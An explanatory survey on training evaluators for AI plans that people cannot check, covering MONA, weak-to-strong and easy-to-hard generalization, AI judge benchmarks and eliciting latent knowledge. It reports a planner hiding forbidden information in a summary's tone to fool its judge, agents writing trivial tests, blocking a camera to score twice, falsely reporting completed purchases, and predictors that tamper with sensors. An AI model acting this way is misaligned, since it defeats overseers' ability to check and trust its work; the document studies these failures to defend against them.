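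The researchers also had an untrained copy of the model make the decisions from the summaries. Early in training, the copy did almost as well as the planner, so the planner was mostly exploiting reactions that any copy would have had. Later the planner did better than the copy, by a gap that grew to about half of the planner's reward. The researchers infer that the planner had developed a code it could read better than the copy could. The size of the gap is weak evidence of this by itself, because a similar gap appeared for a planner that used no code and just got better at deciding from neutral summaries.

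The planner hid what it was doing even without the penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the judge rewarded mentions of nationality, but the planner still left it out and conveyed it through tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject. Whatever the reason, the reward for correct decisions was enough to produce a skill the judge lacked.

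This is Alfour's story on a small scale, with a judge that nobody updated. The judge might have kept up if the researchers had trained it on the planner's summaries. Rewarding results doesn't always produce such tricks, either. The same researchers built an auction game in which two agents could earn more by secretly taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other during training but never settled on one.

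### Advice that nobody can check

Some developers hope to hand AI safety research to AI systems. The difference in training matters a great deal there, because developers can easily reward success at research tasks with known answers, but not good judgement about the safety of a future system. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that human researchers should aim to replace themselves with AI agents they have good grounds to trust, and leave the alignment of much more capable systems to those agents. Yudkowsky asked him for the simple principle behind this, and how people could come to trust an AI system's arguments about alignment if they can't tell good ones from bad.

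Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. Suppose that in 2020 it had wanted an AI system that would say honestly whether the foundation's own forecasts of advanced AI were groundless. It could train the system only on its own material and its own ratings. Whenever it held an essay contest for criticism of its views, its judges gave the prize to somebody who said the risk was even smaller than the foundation thought. A system trained on those ratings would learn to write prize-winning essays. (Another participant thought this was unfair to the foundation's actual forecast, which gave about a 15% chance of such AI before 2036. The example works even with an imaginary foundation.)

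Yudkowsky granted that machine learning can turn the ability to check a solution into the ability to produce one. Where people can't check reliably, he expected training to produce solutions that exploit the flaws in their checking.

Clymer agreed that training a system to say what people want to hear would fail. He first described a chain of simulations, in which an AI system that faithfully imitates an expert doing three months of work helps to build one that imitates six months, then twelve, and eventually decades. Each system would have to cope with only a small shift from the last. Under questioning, he said he didn't expect this to be efficient and had chosen it because it was easy to discuss. He instead expected agents to get most of their ability from tasks with checkable answers, and then some fine-tuning with scalable oversight on tasks that people find hard to check.

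That second answer has the mismatch between outcomes and judgements, because the agent would become capable by learning from results, while people's judgements would have to make it trustworthy. Another participant asked why an agent that performs well on checkable tasks should also be good at judging whether the next AI system is safe.

Clymer replied that people can train the agent to improve its opinions the way careful people do, and then watch how it responds to new evidence, without having to grade its final opinions. If it changes its mind as reasonably as the most reasonable people would, and isn't pretending to be aligned, he expects long reasoning by the agent to turn out about as well as long reasoning by people.

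This answers the essay contest example, because the foundation's judges might be hopeless at grading conclusions about AI and still be able to see that a writer ignored a strong piece of evidence. But the answer depends on how well they judge reasoning, and the judges in Yudkowsky's example could share a blind spot there too, if they find evidence against their own view unpersuasive. Clymer also relies on being able to rule out pretence. A critic in the discussion objected that when developers train against signs of scheming and the signs disappear, they mostly can't tell whether they removed the scheming or taught the system to hide it. Clymer agreed that such work would be tricky, but thought developers could make progress by testing one detection method against another.

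### Rewarding foresight instead of results

One way to make the training comparable again is to stop rewarding the planner for results that the overseer didn't foresee. The method in *MONA*, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, does this by changing the quantity that training maximises. In a situation s, it strengthens the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

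The planner still learns from the immediate reward, but the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later replaces the sum of later rewards. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens after the action.

The change to the training procedure is small. The developers let the agent work through whole episodes as usual, then cut each episode into single steps. They add the approval score to the reward for each step and update the network as if every step were a complete episode, so a reward from step two cannot reinforce what the agent did in step one.

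Invented numbers for the water company illustrate the effect. The planner can choose among four actions, and later rewards come from the company's measurements over the next nine years.

| Action | Reward now | Later measured rewards | Official's approval | Total when training on results | Total under MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair leaking mains | −2 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
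| Move the salt gauge inland | −1 | 18 | 0 | 17 | −1 |
| Adopt a strange but sound pumping pattern | −1 | 12 | 0 | 11 | −1 |

Training on results teaches the planner to move the gauge, which will then show fresh water until the wells are ruined. Under MONA, the planner learns to repair the mains instead. The official only has to see no benefit in moving the gauge, and doesn't need to suspect a trick. But the official also sees no benefit in the strange pumping pattern, so the planner never learns to use it, although it would have served the city better than the repairs.

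In the loan experiment, the researchers gave both methods identical rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the final decision also counted towards the summary. With MONA it didn't, so the planner gained nothing by encoding nationality in the summary's tone. It scored about 0.4, the highest score possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities left its score unchanged.

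A planner that earns less measured reward can produce better work. In a third experiment, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The planner trained on results learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA planner earned less measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back.

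The method still gives up some performance where results are a good measure. *MONA* concedes that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because its value surprised people. But the planner can do more than copy the overseer. If the approval scores are correct about how well an expert would do after each action, a planner that picks the best-scoring action does at least as well as the expert, and with perfect foresight it does as well as any planner could. The researchers advise against using the method on present systems, where they think better monitoring is enough, and propose it for systems whose tricks people could no longer detect.

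How well MONA works with an imperfect AI overseer is less clear. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up, examined a small grid game from the original work. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera with one box and then scoring twice. In the original data, an agent trained on outcomes cheated 91.5% of the time, while a MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. But the MONA agent's approval scores came from a policy already known to play correctly, so its overseer was effectively perfect.

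Heath replaced that overseer with two small learned models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval score. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath blames short training, and the run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely achieves anything has had little chance to discover the cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. The overseer also learned from examples of the cheat, which nobody would have for a plan too dangerous to train on.

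For such plans, the main limitation is step size. MONA removes the incentive to set up a trick over several steps, but not the incentive to make a single step look better than it is. The researchers therefore say that each step should be too small, by a safe margin, to do unacceptable harm on its own. An irreversible decision may not divide into such steps, and then safety depends entirely on whether the overseer judges it correctly. MONA also can't supply the advice Yudkowsky asked about, because judges who approve only reassuring essays will train the planner to write them.

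### Giving the evaluator outcomes too

The other remedy is to improve the evaluator's training rather than restrict the planner's. The evaluator can learn from the results of old plans, so nobody has to carry out a new one. The water company could take a pumping plan from 1995, remove everything written later, and ask the evaluator for the probability that the coastal wells would turn salty within ten years. It could then compare the estimate with the archive's record of what happened.

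A simple penalty makes honest probabilities the best policy. If the evaluator gives a probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the event happened and p² when it didn't. An evaluator that said 30% pays 0.49 if the wells turned salty and 0.09 if they stayed fresh. If such wells in fact turn salty with frequency q, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the evaluator, so the evaluator does best by setting p equal to q, and a persuasive explanation doesn't improve its score. An evaluator trained on human approval lacks this feedback, which bears on Alfour's question about calibration. Developers could score an evaluator the same way on finished research, by asking it which of two proposed experiments gave the better result.

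A language model's original training data may include accounts of the ruined wells, which would let it recall the outcome instead of forecasting it. Developers would therefore need an archive of cases that were settled after that data ends. Research archives also overrepresent experiments that worked, because failures often go unpublished.

Rare disasters are a harder problem. Suppose one archived plan in a thousand ended in ruin. An evaluator that always puts the chance of ruin at zero receives an average penalty of only 0.001, while one that identifies the ruinous plans perfectly receives no penalty. Training barely distinguishes the two, although what the city most needs is an evaluator that can recognise ruinous plans. Developers can give the ruinous cases more weight, but the evaluator still has no more of them to learn from.

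A good forecaster can also undo the protection that MONA provides. *MONA* considers an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market. In the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict that the planner would score well, without revealing the trick. The overseer would then unknowingly reward it. An evaluator trained on archived gauge readings could likewise lead an overseer to unknowingly reward moving the salt gauge, since the readings would improve. It is safer to have the forecaster answer an official's questions about the wells themselves, as Christiano used his evaluator's head, and leave the approval to the official.

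Even a perfect archive would lack results for the most dangerous plans, because it records results only for plans that somebody carried out. If the evaluator condemns a plan that everyone rejected, no result can show whether the evaluator was right. People have sometimes carried out ruinous plans because they expected them to work, and those outcomes are useful labels. If one city's plan ruined its aquifer, for example, that result can help in judging the next city's plan. But nobody has tried the kind of plan Alfour had in mind, and one that went as badly as he feared might leave no survivors to record the result.

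## How far evaluation skill carries from easy tasks to hard ones

When a plan is too dangerous to train on, nobody can check an evaluator's verdict against the outcome. Developers can instead train the evaluator on easy cases and test it on harder ones whose answers they know but have withheld from it. Researchers have run several versions of this experiment since 2023, mostly with exam questions, mathematics and short chat answers.

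### Physics problems at three levels

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses physics problems to explain the design. Suppose people can grade answers at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They train an AI system on level 1 only and see how well it does on level 2. The result is evidence about how well it would do on level 3.

The design works for evaluators too. The water company could train one on one-day pumping schedules, then test it on archived two-year repair plans whose results the company knows. The score would help the company guess how far to trust the evaluator on a ten-year plan for the city's only aquifer.

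The guess is sound only if the step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step from level 1 to level 2. Physics problems might get harder only because a student has to combine more equations. Plans can get harder in that way too, but they can also get longer, or a mistake in them can do more damage. An evaluator that handles one of these changes may not handle the others. Carlsmith notes that the design also fails if an AI system deliberately manipulates the evidence, for instance by working honestly at level 2 to win trust at level 3.

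### Learning from a weaker teacher

Much of the later work builds on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studied a slightly different problem, where people might be able to label hard cases but get many of them wrong. The OpenAI researchers had a small model supervise a large one to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and measured its accuracy, the weak performance.
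2. The small model labelled new examples, and a large model trained on those labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They trained the large model separately on correct labels, which gave a ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from the teacher to the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (ceiling − weak performance)

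Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 72%. The student has gained 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the median share recovered was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's.

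A student can outdo its teacher because it has already learned much from its original training data, so the teacher's labels mainly have to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, even though the training pushed all of them to copy.

Students did worst on the task closest to an evaluator's job, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Perhaps the large model represented the preferences of ChatGPT's raters much less clearly than it represented, for example, whether a sentence was positive. Consistent with that guess, students did better after some extra training on the conversations without any labels.

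These experiments vary the quality of the labels, but the test questions are the same kind as the training questions and are not longer or more consequential. Burns and colleagues name two other differences from the real problem. Their models were trained on a lot of human writing that already showed good performance on such tasks, and there may be no equivalent for future models on tasks beyond human ability. Future models may also be very good at predicting human judgements, which would make it easier for them to learn human mistakes along with the task.

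*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, traces the main limits to the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to generalise well and be well calibrated, and the student must stop training before it fits the teacher's errors. For plans too dangerous to train on, the teacher would be a person or an earlier evaluator, and Alfour wanted to know how well calibrated that teacher would be on them.

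In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again. Anthropic's summary, *automated alignment researchers*, gives the scores for a chat dataset on which a Qwen model with half a billion parameters taught one with four billion. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Over five more days, Claude agents did a total of 800 hours of research and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

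If that result held for other models and tasks, a weak teacher would be much less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2023. But the result comes from one dataset and two small models, and calculating a PGR requires correct labels, both to score the student and to train the ceiling model. A team that keeps whichever method gets the highest PGR is therefore using correct labels, even if no student trains on them.

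Access to the correct labels can make a large difference. Burns and colleagues found that student models often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the teacher's errors. Stopping each student at its best point raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points on the language questions and about 5 on the ChatGPT preferences, but finding that point required the correct labels. For plans too dangerous to train on, developers would have to choose the training method and stopping point using other cases, and hope that those choices carried over.

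### Easy questions and hard questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, kept the labels correct and changed the difficulty of the questions. They trained models on easy questions, tested them on hard ones, and compared the result with training on hard questions:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

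All three terms are accuracies on the hard test. If a model scored 50% untrained, 60% after training on hard questions, and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy training would have recovered 80% of the gap.

In the actual experiments, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. The easy sets included science questions for younger schoolchildren, high-school questions, and word problems that took two or three steps. The corresponding hard sets had science questions for older schoolchildren, college questions, and word problems that took six or more steps. In one test, a model given ten third-grade questions in its prompt did almost as well on college questions as it did when given ten college questions. Hase and colleagues suspect that the easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is.

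Christiano's reply to Alfour relies on something similar, since he hoped that training on answers people can score would make the evaluator's scores reflect what the shared network has already learned. Hase and colleagues mostly tested whether models could answer questions, which is a planner's skill more than an evaluator's. One of their training methods came closer to judging, because it used a simple classifier to score each possible answer from a frozen network's internal state, much like an evaluator's head. They also warn that performance may begin to decline when the gap in difficulty is large enough.

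Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, examined that decline and came to a more pessimistic conclusion. They let the records of thousands of language models determine how hard each question was, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The researchers fitted the formula to the records for six benchmarks, which gave every question a difficulty and every model an ability. They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, then trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine.

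Training helped most on groups closest in difficulty to the training group, and helped less as the gap grew. When the gap was large, training sometimes made the model worse. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, models trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but their performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. The pattern was much the same for seven models from two families.

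Part of the disagreement comes from how the gains are measured. If training on easy questions adds 1 percentage point on hard questions and training on hard questions would add 1.2, Hase's measure gives 83% (1 divided by 1.2), while Kordi and colleagues would report a tiny gain. But the difference in measures can't explain why training on a nearby group worked better than training on a distant one.

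The two teams also disagree about what counts as hard. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures, such as school grade. When Kordi and colleagues compared such measures with their own, they found little relationship on most datasets. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems, and several were negative. A test set that people consider hard may therefore contain many questions that are easy for models, which would make transfer look better than it is.

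This complicates Carlsmith's design, because people choose the difficulty levels. An official could test the evaluator on the company's old plans, from simple to complicated, see it succeed on all of them, and then give it a plan that is simple for engineers but hard for the evaluator. But Kordi and colleagues tested models only on answering, not on judging. The models had up to 14 billion parameters and were trained with a method that changes every weight in the network. The results may reflect that training method more than what a large model can judge.

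In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested evaluators directly. They trained reward models on competition mathematics problems from levels 1 to 3 of a five-level difficulty scale. Some models learned to judge whether each step of a solution was right, some whether the final answer was right, and some both. The researchers then used the models to choose among many attempted solutions to problems from all five levels.

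One way to choose among a model's answers is a weighted vote, which adds up the reward model's scores for each answer. Suppose a model attempts a problem five times. Three attempts end in the answer 12, and the reward model scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The other two end in 15 and score 0.7 and 0.6. A simple majority picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, because its scores total 1.3 and those for 12 total 0.5.

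Adding a reward model trained on easy problems clearly improved on simple voting, especially at levels 4 and 5. The best system chose among 1,024 attempts per problem and solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test set covering all levels. A model of the same size, also trained only on easy problems, solved at most 46.0% with simple voting among 256 attempts. Some of that difference may come from the extra attempts.

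Sun and colleagues provide the most direct support for the idea that an evaluator can learn on easy cases and be useful on harder ones. They argue that this works because judging a solution is easier than producing one, and because people can check a complex solution one step at a time. Many steps in a hard algebra problem also occur in easy ones. Some dangerous plans might be similar, if the danger lies in a single step that resembles a step in an ordinary plan. But in the coastal aquifer example, each day's pumping is harmless by itself, and the damage comes from ten years of it.

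An official would also want to know how often the evaluator is wrong, but Sun and colleagues mainly measured how many problems the whole system solved. A reward model can misjudge many individual solutions and still improve a vote among a thousand of them. The official has one water plan to approve, and even if the planner wrote a thousand, the plans wouldn't converge on one answer that a vote could identify.

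### Features that no longer go together

New cases can differ from the training cases in more than difficulty. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of training and test sets for *Generalization Analogies*, and in most pairs the two sets differed in something other than difficulty. A reward model had to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

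Many of the results looked excellent. A reward model based on the language model LLaMA-30B learned to judge Python programs and then judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy. After training on easy visual pattern puzzles, it scored about 75% on much harder ones.

The researchers then wrote test cases to see what the reward model had learned. One instruction asked for the name of an animal that barks and told the responder not to write in capitals, even though capitals would earn $100. The reward model often gave the response in capitals the higher score. In other tests, it gave higher scores to correct answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones, or to answers that repeated common misconceptions.

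In ordinary training examples, the response that follows the instruction usually also sounds helpful and resembles human writing. Training on such examples doesn't determine which feature the reward model should look for. It can score well by relying on any of them, and it keeps scoring well on history questions and hard puzzles as long as the features occur together. When a response has some of these features but not others, the reward model may rely on the wrong one.

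One of the pairs closely resembles Alfour's story. In its training set, the better actions pursue goals by gathering power and resources in harmless ways. The test set checks whether the reward model then favours actions that gather power in subversive ways. Accuracy was much lower on the two groups of tests that the researchers designed to expose such errors than on the other groups.

Clymer and colleagues collected the 15 most difficult pairs into a benchmark and tried seven training methods on it. Even the best method scored near or below chance on six of the pairs. Its stated confidence had a root-mean-square error of about 30 percentage points, which is the kind of miscalibration Alfour worried about. Larger reward models did better when the test set was simply very different from the training set, but not when it separated features that usually go together.

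When the reward models were given up to 650 examples of the kind they were tested on, their accuracy was close to perfect on most of the sets, although the researchers caution that some of that accuracy may come from new facts or superficial clues in the examples. Developers lack such examples for plans too dangerous to carry out.

LLaMA-30B is far weaker than current models, and the $100 trick might not work on them. But the underlying problem depends less on the model's ability, because a more capable evaluator can also learn the wrong one of two features that always appear together in its training.

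### Judging single answers

Tests on ordinary work show how well AI judges perform before any of these difficulties arise. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models and prompted judges, giving them four responses at a time. In most parts of the test only one response was right, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives percentage scores for the best performer and two general language models acting as judges.

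| Judge | Average | Facts | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

The precise instructions were requests such as answering without the letter u. A few lines of code can check that, yet the best judge picked the wrong response a third of the time. The safety part of the test covers whether a response rightly refuses or answers a request, based on categories the researchers defined in advance, so the judges' high scores there don't mean they can foresee harm.

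It is also uncertain how well such scores predict a judge's usefulness in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their new version were good predictors of how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. They found that training results also depended on the reward model's origin, and could get much worse if it was not built on a model of the same lineage as the planner. This fits Christiano's preference for a shared network.

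*RewardBench 2* was still in use a year later, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested AI judges on most of it. The benchmark covers only single responses to single prompts, so it provides little evidence of how well an evaluator performs when it has to follow a long series of actions.

### Judging long runs and research papers

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on longer tasks. The researchers collected 1,302 runs in which AI agents used websites to shop, post on forums or update company records. Six experts decided whether each run had achieved its goal. When a second expert checked a sample, the two agreed 89.3% of the time. The researchers compared 12 AI judges' verdicts with the experts'.

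The main measure was precision, the share of a judge's approved runs that had succeeded. A judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest precision, 69.8%, so about three in ten of its approvals were wrong. It also rejected about 17% of the runs that had succeeded.

The same judge had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, and 63.0% on WorkArena++, where the agent has to plan and complete several tasks in sequence. That looks like a steep decline with difficulty and length, but precision also depends on how often the agents succeed. Let s be the share of runs that succeed, t the share of successful runs that the judge approves, and f the share of failed runs that it approves. Then

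precision = st / (st + (1 − s)f)

Suppose a judge always approves 80% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones. If 70% of runs succeed, its precision is 0.56/0.59, or 95%. If 15% succeed, which is about what the experts found on WorkArena++, its precision falls to 0.12/0.205, or 59%. A judge could show the whole decline without getting any worse at judging. The published precision figures alone aren't enough to determine how much of the real decline came from harder judgements.

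False approvals harm the official either way. If a planner works beyond its ability and most of its plans are bad, an approval from the same evaluator is less likely to be correct than when most of the plans were good.

Lù and colleagues also asked whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that might have unintended side effects. A judge based on the smaller GPT-4o mini flagged runs for this, but the experts agreed with only about 7% of its flags. Depending on what the researchers showed it, the judge caught between 32% and 76% of the runs in which the experts found such actions. An official deciding whether to approve a plan for the only aquifer would most want to know about side effects, but could easily come to ignore flags that are wrong more than nine times in ten.

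Many false approvals occurred because the judge relied on the agent's own account of what it had done. In one run, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart but never paid, and the judge marked the purchase as complete. In another, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but reported that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the error. More information didn't always help. The GPT-4o mini judge was slightly less precise with a screenshot and a text description of the page than with the screenshot alone.

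These judges saw the completed run, including the final state of the web page, and only had to decide whether it matched the request. An evaluator of a plan too dangerous to train on would not have that advantage, because it would have to predict the final state. However, the judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and both agents and judges have improved a lot since, so the figures are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes judges make than of how often current judges make them.

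Research is harder to score because there is often no final state that shows whether it was good. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared papers written by AI agents with 200 human submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, using a score called SAR. Accepted human papers averaged 5.59, papers by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code averaged 5.45, and rejected human papers averaged 5.34.

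The scores of Claude Code's papers had a standard deviation of 0.70. If the human papers' scores varied as much and followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accepted paper would score higher than a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time. A score of 5.45 is therefore very weak evidence of whether the conference would have accepted a paper, and the conference's decision is itself only the opinion of a few reviewers.

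### What known answers can show about untrainable plans

Only the studies by Hase, Kordi and Sun and their respective colleagues, and a few of the pairs that Clymer and colleagues built, test the step from easy tasks to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested learning from a weaker teacher, as did Wen and colleagues, and *RewardBench 2* measures accuracy on ordinary requests. *AgentRewardBench* tests longer tasks of varying difficulty, but a run on a shopping site is short compared with ten years of pumping. None of these studies tests higher stakes, because a judge's mistakes in them have no serious consequences.

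High stakes alone don't make a plan harder to judge. An evaluator that can predict seawater intrusion in a well the city can spare should be able to predict it in one the city needs, because the hydrology is the same. If a plan is dangerous for reasons that also occur in ordinary cases, but finding them takes more steps, the results of Sun and colleagues are grounds for moderate optimism.

The plans Alfour had in mind probably differ from ordinary ones in other ways too. They would be unprecedented, and they might pose dangers that people have never had reason to look for. That makes them more like the cases in which Clymer and colleagues separated features that usually go together. Those researchers could see the failures because they knew the right answers. With an untrainable plan, a mistaken approval by the evaluator or the official would look the same as a correct one.

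Carlsmith makes a related distinction between three kinds of research. Some work can be measured by a number that goes up when the work is good. Ordinary science can be checked with experiments and mathematics, and people have a strong record of telling good science from bad. Conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, has no such measure or checks, so people have to evaluate it by thinking about it, and Carlsmith considers them much less reliable at this. Judging an unprecedented plan is partly conceptual work, but the experiments on evaluators come almost entirely from fields with a number or an answer key. It may be hard to find any level 2 problems for the conceptual part, because experts would disagree about the answers.

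Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful, because AI systems that do ordinary science well could run a huge number of experiments on evaluators, including on how their skill generalises. Wen and colleagues' agents are an early example of such systems. Carlsmith also warns that researchers can usually try again after a failed experiment, but may not be able to after a critical mistake in a safety argument.

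The standard of proof is higher because there is no second chance. Suppose an evaluator reviews n plans already known to be harmful and approves none of them. If it falsely approved harmful plans at a rate p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence, that chance must be below 0.05, which takes about 3,000 harmful plans without a mistake. *AgentRewardBench*, the work of six experts, contains only 1,302 runs, including successes. Even a perfect record on 3,000 plans would rule out that rate only for similar plans.

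## When the model knows a plan is bad and the evaluator does not say so

Suppose a planner proposes a pumping schedule that happens to flush the city's salt gauge with fresh water shortly before each reading. The gauge will show fresh water for years while the sea moves into the aquifer. An evaluator might approve the schedule because its network does not represent the flushing. Or the network might represent the flushing well enough to predict every reading, and the evaluator might still tell the official that the wells will stay fresh.

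Christiano raised this problem of latent knowledge with Alfour. Latent knowledge is what a model's internal computation represents about the world, whether or not it appears in the model's answers. A more capable network will have more of it, but that doesn't make the evaluator any more likely to include it in its answers.

### A diamond behind a camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the problem using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences for one whose predicted video people would like. Most of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video.

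Some sequences swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a robber has left with the real one. The video looks perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have worked out that the swap or the tampering would happen. Christiano and colleagues treat this as the clearest case of a model knowing that its answer is wrong, because the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while answering that the event did not happen.

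They propose adding a second head to the network, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. It does the same job as the evaluator's head in Christiano's discussion with Alfour. People can train the reporter only on cases simple enough that they can be sure what happened, and they hope it will also answer honestly when they can't tell.

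### Two reporters with the same score

At least two reporters would do well in that training. One is the direct translator, which converts what the network has worked out into human terms. For example, the network might track what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of where the diamond is. The translator searches the points, finds the diamond in a robber's bag, and answers that it is gone.

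The human simulator does not use most of what the network has inferred. It predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

A standard training loss penalises a reporter according to the probability p that it gave to the labelled answer, averaged over N cases:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Suppose people label 10,000 cases and are right about every one. In each case, what is true and what a person would believe are the same, so both reporters can give the labelled answer a probability of 99%. Each case adds −ln 0.99 to the total loss, so both reporters have an average loss of about 0.010. The loss therefore doesn't push gradient descent toward either reporter, and adding another million cases of the same kind wouldn't change that.

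The reporters give different answers when a plan deceives the observer. When the diamond is fake, the translator might give a 1% chance that the real one is in the room, and the simulator 99%. Their answers about the pumping schedule would differ in the same way, because an official who saw the gauge readings would believe that the wells were fresh.

Mistakes in the labels favor the simulator over the honest translator. The two have equal loss only if people label every case correctly. Suppose a trick fooled people in 100 of the 10,000 cases. The simulator predicts those mistakes too, so its loss stays at 0.010. The translator gave each of those 100 labels a probability of only 1%, so its loss on each is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Its average loss rises to about 0.056, more than five times the simulator's.

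### What gradient descent has the option to do

The tie reveals a gap in Christiano's argument that gradient descent will produce an evaluator that reports the planner's beliefs unless a different one scores better. Gradient descent could instead produce a human simulator that scores equally well. It also changes the network in small steps from its starting point, so it can settle on an evaluator that is not the best available.

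The argument therefore shows that a good solution exists, but not that training will find it. Christiano's own report had said a year earlier that it was unclear which of the two reporters gradient descent would find. Which one it finds depends on which is easier to reach from the starting network.

One reason for optimism is that the network has already inferred what is going on, so translating that into words may be the most natural way to answer. But a large language model has also learned in great detail what people would say about almost anything. Christiano and colleagues expect it to become less and less clear whether such models use words to explain their own beliefs or to predict a human's.

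### Better labels

We can separate the reporters by finding cases where the label is right but an observer would be wrong. For example, a trusted person could secretly operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong.

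But a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, answers correctly. That reporter still fails if the system's attack depends on a property of transistors that nobody knows about.

AI assistants could teach people more about transistors. Christiano and colleagues consider the best case, in which debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling all produce assistants that do science well and describe the results honestly. Even then, a model may learn some things through gradient descent with far fewer resources than any method would need to make a person understand them. A future version of AlphaFold, the network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need much less computation to train than a model that could explain why proteins fold into those shapes. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people the available resources could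 produce would still miss whatever only the predictor had learned.

This is a serious limit on recursive evaluation. Its assistants can help an official with anything they can find and explain with reasonable effort. If the planner's network contains information beyond that, the official's scores can't reward an evaluator for revealing it, even if every round of assistance works as intended.

### Penalties and their counterexamples

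Developers could also look at how a reporter computes its answers. They would add a penalty to the loss:

total = loss + λ × penalty

λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the reporters have equal losses, the one with the smaller penalty has the lowest total for any positive λ. The hard part is finding a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator.

Complexity is an obvious candidate, but the translator may not remain simpler than the simulator as the network grows. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which stays the same size. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the network's concepts to human ones, but that dictionary grows with the network. If the network represents the world as atoms or fields, the rule for counting the people in a room could become longer than a description of how a person would count them.

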